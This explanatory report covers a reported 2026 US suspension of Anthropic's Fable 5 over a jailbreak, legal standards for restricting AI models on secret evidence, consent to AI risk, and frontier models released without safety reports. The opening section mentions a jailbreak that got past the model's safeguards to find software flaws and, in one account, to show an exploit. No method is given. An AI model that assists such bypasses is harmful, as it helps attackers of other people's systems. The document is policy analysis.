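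Anthropic saw little of the evidence behind the order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, though it had also read a report that it believed was behind the order.

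The report is said to have come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a far more alarming account, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

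Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* gives an account in between, in which the model mostly identified flaws in code but in one case showed how to exploit one. When access returned, Anthropic (2026) wrote that other models it had tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Both sides may have been partly right. A narrow jailbreak that reveals nothing dangerous can still be a sign that somebody will find a worse one. But the department never published its evidence, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the dispute ended in private letters, with no public standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

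Legion, a legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued over the letter, though Anthropic did not. Legion employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked a federal court on June 23 to set the order aside. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to block.

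### Requests that courts cannot easily review

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that agrees to such a request has no rule or order to challenge in court.

Much of the appeal of a voluntary framework may be that it is less exposed to legal challenge. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the courts would have quickly stopped a compulsory licensing system, because the June executive order cites no statute that would authorise one. Companies may cooperate without being compelled, since they get to help write the rules.

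*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how government contracts could make the framework compulsory without a rule requiring it. An agency that buys AI software might favour suppliers whose models have been through the review, and later refuse to buy from anyone else. Security checks for cloud services began as official guidance, became a practical condition of selling to the government, and were eventually written into law. A losing bidder could challenge the terms of the contract, but might not be able to challenge the classified benchmark behind them.

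A request backed by a threat, however, can be challenged in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views on guns. An AI developer could bring a similar claim, but it would have to show that officials had threatened it in order to suppress speech. Developers that hope for government contracts also have good reasons not to sue.

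### TikTok and the classified evidence

The closest precedent for a ban on a mass-market product is *TikTok v. Garland*. TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users. In March 2024 a House committee heard classified evidence about the app and voted 50 to 0 for a bill requiring ByteDance to sell it or leave the American market. Congress passed a version of the bill the next month.

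Voters could not judge how good the evidence was. After one classified briefing, Representative Sara Jacobs said nothing in it was unique to TikTok. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn were alarmed by what they had heard and asked the government to declassify it.

TikTok and some of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. The government offered the D.C. Circuit classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The judges upheld the law in December 2024 without relying on that evidence. In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law, with no dissents, and said it had considered only the public record.

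That record was strong enough because it showed that TikTok collected a great deal of data about its users and their contacts, and that Chinese law can require companies to help the country's intelligence services. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China might obtain Americans' data through the app as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and did not require proof that it had already done so.

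Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the court had not considered the classified evidence. He wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" because people normally get to see the government's evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue. He said there might be a fair way to use such evidence but did not propose one. The Supreme Court has therefore not decided whether a ban like this could rest on classified evidence alone.

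An AI restriction would be harder to defend on public facts. Anyone could look up who owned TikTok and what Chinese law required, but the evidence that a frontier model is dangerous is often a test result. The government had some public evidence in June. Anthropic had published a good deal about the hacking abilities of its Mythos models, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. Those facts could help justify restricting Mythos 5, but they show much less about Fable 5, because that dispute was over whether its safeguards worked.

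TikTok's lawyers also had a statute to challenge and about nine months to prepare before the ban was due to take effect, while Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy.

### The right to answer the evidence

A company can sometimes get past a bar on ordinary court review by arguing that the government took its property without due process of law, which the Constitution forbids. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, did this after it bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training range in Oregon in 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, told Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects, and neither he nor CFIUS showed the company any evidence.

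In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a right to know about the president's decision, see the unclassified evidence behind it and respond, even though the law did not allow courts to review the decision itself. The government could still keep the classified evidence secret. The ruling did not give Ralls a right to keep the wind farms, and the company settled the case the following year.

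*Ralls* would help a company in Anthropic's position. A report by another company's researchers does not start out classified, so the government would need a good reason to withhold it from the developer. In an emergency, officials may act before hearing the company's objections, but they must still hear them afterwards. Anthropic had something like a hearing in its private negotiations.

The government could reply that Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court said in 1904. A developer still waiting for permission to release a model would have an even weaker claim to have lost something. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, therefore advise legislators to define exactly what a lab is entitled to and from when. Customers have a problem too, because they usually hold only a contract. Legion, for example,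 claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

European judges have demanded more. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him of the evidence. The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him again, finding that the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. Authorities may keep sensitive evidence from the person concerned, but if they also keep it from the court, the judges must decide without it.

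American judges sometimes rely on evidence that the affected party has not seen. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American licences after examining classified evidence that the pilots could not read. The court considered that the pilots were foreigners living abroad, so an American developer could expect more procedural protection.

### When a duty to disclose prevents protection

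A strict duty to publish evidence can also stop an agency from protecting people. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to some studies if the underlying data were not public. Its supporters said they were ending "secret science". Critics replied that the rule would sideline some of the best research on pollution, because it depends on confidential medical records.

One such study, by Harvard researchers, followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities from the 1970s. After allowing for smoking and other differences, the researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. They had promised the participants confidentiality, so they could not simply post the records online. A federal judge threw out the EPA's rule within a month, on procedural grounds.

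The same duty would be even more awkward for AI. If an agency could act only on evidence it could publish in full, it could restrict a slightly dangerous model but not one that had produced a working attack on hospital computers.

Notice and comment can also take a year or more, and a developer may release several models in that time. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary procedure may be too burdensome for AI. The Administrative Procedure Act does let agencies skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. But a court can reject that justification, and officials could not plausibly call every new model an emergency for years.

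Independent researchers checked the Harvard study without publishing anyone's medical records. The Health Effects Institute, funded by the EPA and the motor industry, arranged for them to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main findings. A court reviewing a secret AI test could ask for a similar independent check, and a second laboratory could repeat a hacking test in days.

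### What a court would need to uphold a restriction

Under current export-control law, the Commerce Department could probably repeat its June action and defeat a claim that it had exceeded its powers. A restriction that had to survive ordinary court review or a serious constitutional challenge would need much stronger support.

A rule or ban based on secret evidence would need a statute that clearly covers AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if judges apply this doctrine to AI, only new legislation could support a lasting federal system of review.

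The agency would also need to put its finding in writing before it acted. American courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, and they have little to review if the evidence was only spoken. For a jailbreak, the record should include which version of the model the testers used, how often the technique worked and what it allowed them to do. It should also include the results of the same test on rival models, since Anthropic's main defence was that those models could do what Fable 5 had done.

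The developer would need enough information to respond. Moloney (2025) argues that companies on the Entity List should receive national security reasons based on facts, and an AI developer could get at least that much. For example, officials might give a summary stating that testers got the model to write working attacks on unpatched software in seven of 20 attempts. For a jailbreak, officials should usually give the developer the full method too, so that it can fix the weakness.

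The judge would then have to see all the evidence, unless the government could win on the public record as it did against TikTok. Few judges could spot a badly designed hacking test on their own, especially if they heard only from the officials who ran it. A lawyer and a technical expert with security clearances could question those officials in a closed hearing on the developer's behalf. Congress has set up similar arrangements before. A 1980 law lets judges in criminal trials replace classified evidence with unclassified summaries, and since 2015 the secret surveillance court has been able to call on cleared outside lawyers and technical experts.

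Finally, the restriction would have to fit the danger. A fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence could support strict limits on users in those countries, but it is a weak reason to cut off Legion's programmers in Canada. Proof that a safeguard had failed could support withdrawing the model from everyone until the developer repaired it, and the judge would then need to know who would test the repair.

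## Whether users and non-users can consent to risks they are not told about

A court ruling on whether a restriction on a frontier model was lawful does not settle whether the people exposed to the model agreed to the risk. The usual standard for such agreement, informed consent, comes from medicine, where the patient must also be capable of making the decision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

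In 1963 researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn (Bromwich and Millum, 2013). They told the patients that they were testing their resistance to disease, but not that the cells were cancerous. One of the researchers, Chester Southam, thought that the cells were harmless and that the word "cancer" would frighten people for no reason. He may well have been right that the cells were harmless, but the patients could not consent to something they did not know about. An official who hides a test result about an AI product because the public might overreact is using the same reasoning as Southam.

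### What a user can agree to

If an accountant uses a chatbot to answer tax questions, her consent to its risks depends on what the developer discloses, how much of it she understands, whether she chooses freely and whether she can refuse.

A company does not have to tell an accountant everything about its chatbot for her to consent to the risks of using it. One legal standard in medicine requires doctors to tell patients whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. The accountant would want to know how often the chatbot gets tax law wrong and whether it might leak her clients' data, but its score on a virology test has little bearing on her own safety.

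Bioethicists also distinguish between undiscovered dangers and concealed ones. A patient can give informed consent to a new drug even if it has side effects that scientists have not yet found. Similarly, a developer that hides a danger it has found may invalidate anyone's consent, but not if it tested honestly and missed the danger.

Understanding is a harder requirement to meet. Millum and Bromwich note in *Informed Consent* that participants in clinical trials often understand the risks poorly, even though researchers have to explain them. Someone who ticks a box to open a chatbot account probably understands even less. If valid consent required full understanding, hardly anyone's consent would be valid. In their 2013 paper, Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent can be valid even if a person has not understood everything the researcher had to disclose.

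Some philosophers also accept consent from people who know they don't fully understand a risk and go ahead anyway. A user could consent in this way if a developer announced that it had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and was withholding the result. She could not if the developer kept the test itself secret, because she would not know that any information was missing.

The accountant's choice may not be free either. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is or should be. Under this definition, a firm may coerce staff if it threatens to sack them for not using its chatbot, but not if it merely encourages them to use it. Medical ethics is often stricter. A patient whose own doctor invites her into a study may fear worse care if she declines, and many ethicists doubt that her consent is voluntary even if the doctor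 has made no threat. An employee whose manager recommends a chatbot could have a similar fear.

Finally, a participant in a medical trial can leave at any time. The accountant can close her account, if her employer lets her, and the chatbot will give her no more bad tax advice. But a criminal could still use the same model to attack the hospital where she is a patient.

### Dangers to other people

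In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) distinguishes between people who are exposed to a risk, people who benefit from it and people who decide about it. These roles can overlap, and a developer's executives have all three. The accountant is exposed and benefits, but decides only whether to use the product. A farmer who has never used a chatbot is exposed, may get little or no benefit, and has no part in the decisions.

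The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments, but generally named other groups as the most vulnerable.

Users of an AI product can accept a risk to themselves, but they can't accept it on behalf of non-users, who have no transaction to refuse. If the developer sent its complete safety report to every household in the world, non-users would know more about the danger but still have no way to avoid it. Disclosure alone therefore cannot make individual consent possible for them.

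An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose 1 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people use a model that adds a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people.

- The expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 100 a year.
- Non-users are 7.2 billion of the 8.2 billion people, or about 88%. If the victims are random, about 88 of the 100 expected deaths are among non-users.
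- Each person's chance of dying this way in a given year is 100 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 82 million.

A user who learned all this would have almost no selfish reason to give up the model, and giving it up would achieve almost nothing. Even if the danger rose in proportion to the number of users, one person who quit would prevent only one ten-millionth of an expected death a year, and nearly all of that benefit would go to other people. The actual effect would be smaller, because the danger comes mainly from a few criminals, who would keep using the model after an ordinary user quit.

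The average of 100 deaths a year is also misleading, because in almost every year nobody would die. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains when such averages are useful. If experts expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the belts will save about 100 people a year, because there are enough accidents for luck to even out. An event that happens once in 100,000 years is too rare for that. A government could reasonably spend more to prevent this attack than to prevent 100 ordinary deaths a year. To make that choice, it would need to know the size of the possible disaster as well as the average.

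In *Burying Uncertainty*, a book on nuclear waste, Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1993) argues that whether a risk is acceptable depends not only on its size but also on whether anyone could prevent it, whether the people exposed have agreed to it, and whether some of them bear an unfair share. She criticises American officials for treating buried waste as acceptable if, after a thousand years, it would be about as dangerous as natural uranium ore. A defender of the model might reason in a similar way, replying that people accept much larger dangers from nature.

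### When people may put others at risk

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would make ordinary life impossible. Hansson points out that any resident of a town could then forbid everyone else to drive there, and the drivers could forbid the resident to heat a house with coal. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, therefore starts from the view that people need consent to impose some risks on others but not all, though it is difficult to say which risks require it.

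In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harming someone still violates that person's rights. He thought a simple cut-off, such as one in a million, was inadequate. His reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), was that people who believe in such rights think stealing even a penny violates them, so they have no minimum for harms and no obvious basis for a minimum probability.

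Nozick thought that society could ban some risky activities, as long as it compensated people the ban disadvantaged. For example, it might have to pay taxi fares for someone with epilepsy who is no longer allowed to drive. He did not think it was always enough to let people take risks and pay for any harm they caused, because some could not pay, and people at risk would live in fear of being hurt even if they expected compensation.

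Compensating victims would be hard in the case of the invented model. At $10 million a life, close to the figure American regulators use, the attack would cost $100 trillion, which is most of the world's yearly output. No developer could pay that, and nobody can compensate the dead. A developer could easily pay the average cost of $1 billion a year, or $1 per user, into a fund, but the fund would need about 100,000 years to collect enough for one attack. Nobody could set the payments without the risk finding, either. Shrader-Frechette makes a related objection to the legal limits on what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The limits leave victims with most of the cost of a large accident, and she asks why an industry that considers its sites safe would need them.

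In her essay "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that turning on her stove accidentally kills her neighbour. She held that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. Her critics have struggled to see how both can be true. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, describes a different objection from the philosopher John Oberdiek, who argues that we should judge a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have had beforehand, not by facts that come out later. He adds that people have a duty to take reasonable care to look for that evidence before they act.

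Oberdiek's view makes risk findings very important. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models, one after a careful test with reassuring results and the other after an alarming test. The first developer has a good defence and the second does not, even if nobody misuses either model. Outsiders can't tell them apart without the findings.

In *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, Smith (2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a careful driver kills someone, the death usually calls for an explanation, such as a burst tyre. If a man plays Russian roulette with a stranger, a fatal shot needs no special explanation, however many chambers the gun has. If criminals got past an AI developer's well-tested filter and carried out an attack, that would need explaining. If the developer knew that the filter failed one time in five,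 the attack would look more like the roulette case.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that a fair exchange can override it. You may drive through my town because I may drive through yours, and we both gain from living in a society with cars. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. The farmer might gain overall if the model speeds up the discovery of medicines that reach his village. To find out, somebody has to compare these benefits with the dangers, but while the developer will gladly advertise the benefits, it may prefer not to publish the dangers.

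Other philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the best average result. If the invented model saved 1,000 lives a year, they would accept the 100 expected deaths. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. This might rule the model out because of the people killed in an attack, but a patient who dies for lack of a new medicine is just as badly off. In both versions, the people choosing have to know the facts about the danger, so an outsider cannot carry out the thought experiment if the finding is secret.

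### Consent by a community

Groups may be able to consent to risks where individuals can't. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compares consent to treatment with consent to technology. Patients rarely dispute that medicine should cure people, so they need to decide only about the treatment, whereas people often disagree about whether a new technology is worth having. Asveld concludes that people should have a say in more of the decisions leading up to a new technology, but that each person should have less power over the outcome than a patient has.

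Governments have tried something like this when choosing where to bury nuclear waste. In 1987 the US Congress told officials to study only one site for the most radioactive waste, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Shrader-Frechette reports that 80% of Nevadans opposed it. The state's governor formally objected in 2002 and Congress overrode him, but the site never opened.

Sweden gave its municipalities a much stronger power to refuse. Voters in Storuman and Malå rejected further work on a nuclear waste repository in the 1990s, and the waste company looked elsewhere. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station, received money to hire its own experts and examine the plans. In 2020 its council voted to accept the repository. This was collective consent with real disclosure and chance to refuse, although the decision also bound residents who opposed the repository.

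A waste site mainly endangers the people who live near it, but a frontier model may put everyone in the world at risk. If a town refuses to host a data centre, the developer can run the model somewhere else, and the town will be in about as much danger as before.

Future generations have no vote on how nuclear waste is stored today. Shrader-Frechette proposes storing it, at least for the next century, where people can monitor and retrieve it, in communities that have negotiated the terms. Later generations could then learn about the danger and choose a different way to handle the waste. AI models leave a similar choice open only if they stay on the developer's servers.

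### Research on patients who cannot be asked

American law has a detailed rule for exposing people to risk without their consent. A patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious with a severe head injury can't agree to join a trial, and there may be no time to find her family. If researchers always had to obtain consent, they could hardly test emergency treatments. According to *Research Without Consent* (2003), such research had almost stopped for nearly four years before the government introduced an exception in 1996. The FDA called it a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

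The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets the conditions. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer the patients themselves a prospect of direct benefit. A committee that reviews the ethics of research must approve the trial, with the agreement of a doctor who is not taking part in it. Several further conditions partly replace the missing consent:

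| Emergency research requires | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Consultation with the communities where the trial will take place | Public hearings before release |
| Publication of the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand | A safety report before release |
| An independent committee to monitor the data | Overseers who can see secret findings |
| An attempt to ask the family whether they object, and a right to leave the trial | None for non-users |
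| Publication of the results afterwards | Publication of findings after a fixed period |

The monitoring committee usually sees results that the researchers and the public cannot, because early figures could bias the trial. This secrecy is compatible with the rest of the rule, which is public, and ends when the researchers publish the results. The rule requires consultation with the community but not its consent, so the ethics committee can approve a trial that some residents oppose.

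Consultation is worth little if the organisers hide what they know. From 2003 to 2006, researchers used the exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on badly injured patients. The maker, Northfield Laboratories, had to inform the communities first, and residents could wear a bracelet to refuse. In 2006 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Northfield had not published an earlier trial on surgical patients. In that trial, 10 of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks within a week, compared with none of the 71 who received blood. Northfield disputed that its product was to blame, but residents deciding whether to object or wear the bracelet would surely have wanted to know about the heart attacks.

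An AI developer would also struggle to meet the direct benefit requirement. The unconscious patient might die without the experimental treatment, but the farmer faced no danger that a chatbot could have reduced.

### How secrecy reaches people who buy nothing

Governments impose many risks without asking each person. They can change a speed limit without every driver's consent, even if the change affects how many people die. Elected representatives decide, and voters can remove them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as unsolved the question of what risk from a frontier model is acceptable, and lists members of the affected public among those who should help answer it.

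Non-users can influence the danger by voting, campaigning, suing or persuading officials, but not by choosing a different chatbot. Secrecy therefore harms them mainly through politics. If a legislature doesn't know that a model has become much better at helping novices make a virus, it may not require stronger safeguards, which would leave the farmer at greater risk than necessary. A warning label of the kind product law requires would help the accountant more than the farmer, who would gain more from a published risk estimate that legislators could act on.

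For non-users, the harm to consent overlaps heavily with the harms to public debate and legitimacy, so a critic who counts the three separately may be counting some of the same damage more than once.

Congress also doesn't represent most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if the victims in the invented example are random, about 96 of the 100 expected deaths would be abroad. Congress didn't represent foreigners exposed to fallout from American nuclear tests either. Other governments could act for their citizens by restricting a model or preparing for an attack, but only if those governments have the findings. The US government could share the findings with them without publishing them, but their voters still wouldn't know.

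### Whether voters have consented to the secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can reply that voters consented to it when they elected a government with the power to classify information. A patient may similarly tell her doctor to spare her the details and decide for her, and many bioethicists accept this because informed consent is a right she can waive.

They are more comfortable with such a waiver if the patient can change her mind and ask for the details later. They usually disapprove of a patient giving her doctor permission to do anything at all. A waiver also covers only her own treatment. American voters can't waive a foreign farmer's right to know, and voters on the losing side may never have wanted to waive their own.

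O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, identifies another limit. People consent to something under a particular description, and that doesn't mean they consent to everything that follows from it. Someone who agrees that officials may "protect military secrets" has not necessarily agreed that they may hide the dangers of a product on a billion phones. Voters could agree to that too, but only if they were asked and the rules of secrecy were open to debate. Thompson calls this openness to debate second-order publicity.

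The reply is strongest when officials say that they are withholding something and why. Voters could object to the silence about the encryption weaknesses once the December statements had announced it, but they could not object to the reported June instruction to CAISI until journalists revealed it.

Even a well-informed vote would not amount to consent in the medical sense. A speed limit binds a driver who voted against it, but a surgeon can't operate on a patient because her neighbours voted for the operation. An election can give officials the authority to keep a secret, and that may be enough to make their decision legitimate, but the people exposed to the danger still haven't consented to it. Developers can't claim even this authority for findings they withhold on their own initiative. The law may allow them to keep quiet, but nobody elected them to decide what risks other people should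 run.

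## Public and legislative reaction to models released without safety reports, 2024–2026

Until 2026, no American law required developers to publish a safety report on a new model. Developers had promised such reports, but several released major models with the report late or missing.

### What the developers had promised

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other companies pledged at the White House to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes two similar promises that Google made later, under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI joined the Seoul pledge but not the White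 House one.

The Seoul pledge let companies withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. None of the pledges carried a penalty, so a company that broke one faced only criticism.

### Seven releases

| Model | Released | Safety report | Missing at release | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | Full test results | Details would follow |
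| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | The report | It had tested the tool before launch and wanted more tests before widening access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025, with more detail on April 28 | The report | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | The report | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | Dated August 20, 2025 | The report | None, though an adviser said xAI had run tests |
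| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | February 12, 2026 | A week later, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | New test results | Tests of an earlier model applied |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 8, 2026 | Later in 2026 | The report | None reported |

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o 87 days after launching the model. The report was late, but McKay called it "very detailed" in *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. OpenAI had already announced the main conclusion at launch, that no risk rated above "medium". Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release only models rated "medium" or below. Until the report came out, readers had little evidence to check that rating against.

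Deep Research is a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first sold it to customers paying $200 a month and published the safety report on the day it extended access to $20 subscribers, according to Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the tool was rigorously tested before launch. OpenAI also ran more tests in the weeks before the wider release. Releasing a product in stages is sensible, but OpenAI could have told its first customers what it already knew. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser quoted in *We’re in Deep Research*, regretted that the company had not offered even a brief account of its attempts to make the tool misbehave.

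### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model was ready for full production. But TIME points out that Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

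The labels also changed. Google's April report called the March model a "preview", and a later version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* called it "experimental". Some models never reach full release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model. A promise to report at full release would therefore never have required a report on it.

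The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a short section on safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its tests (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google denied breaking its commitments. The longer version of April 28 found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google later told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute was one of them but had received the model only after its release. The institute's tests therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it.

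OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the best available, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. A company spokesperson said there would therefore be no separate report, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). But a model can be dangerous without being the most powerful. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks, though below the company's limit. Kahn and Nolan observe that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that limit.

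### Grok 4's biology scores

xAI released Grok 4 with no report and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety who advised xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names biology as the "area of highest concern". The consumer version scored 71% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the business version scored 60%. Both scores are far above the expert virologists' 22.1%, although that figure isn't limited to text questions. xAI had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low.

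xAI did not date the filters in its report, so the public still can't tell whether they were in place in July. It is also unclear when the report became public. It is marked as last updated on August 20, but TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had yet to release one. For at least six weeks, anybody could use a model that outscored virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, while outsiders had no official results to use in debating its safeguards. A rival or a university could have run some of the same tests, but not with the model's safeguards removed, as xAI did.

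### Letters and criticism from rivals

On June 4, 2024, three weeks after the launch of GPT-4o, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their models but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and protect staff who went public when other methods failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Although the letter was more about silenced employees than late safety reports, employees are often the only people who know what a missing report would have contained.

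In July *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. Five US senators then wrote to Sam Altman, asking among other things whether the government could test OpenAI's next major model before release, and whether the company would stop enforcing agreements that kept former staff quiet. Altman soon announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, early access. The GPT-4o report came out about two and a half weeks after the letter, but OpenAI had promised it in May, so the letter may not have influenced its release.

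On August 29, 2025, British parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind, the company he heads, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for safety reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks.

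Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter when it came out, and the page now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. This is good evidence that campaigners could interest politicians in a missing report, but it doesn't show that many voters cared.

The sharpest criticism of xAI came from its competitors' employees. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 without a report "reckless" and wondered whether xAI's tests would have shown a need for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that other labs, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, normally published such reports, according to Futurism. Both men worked for companies that would gain if customers distrusted xAI, and OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1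 without a report. But xAI could have answered them by publishing its results, and the biology scores suggest that Marks's question was reasonable.

### A veto and two laws

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models before most of these releases. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and maintain the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. *They Asked for Regulation*, a critical blog post from Controlplane Labs, blames industry lobbying for the veto.

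Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency. Wiener then rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow that recommendation. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It relies on disclosure and omits SB 1047's audits and shutdown rule. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, part of what the "right to warn" letter had asked for.

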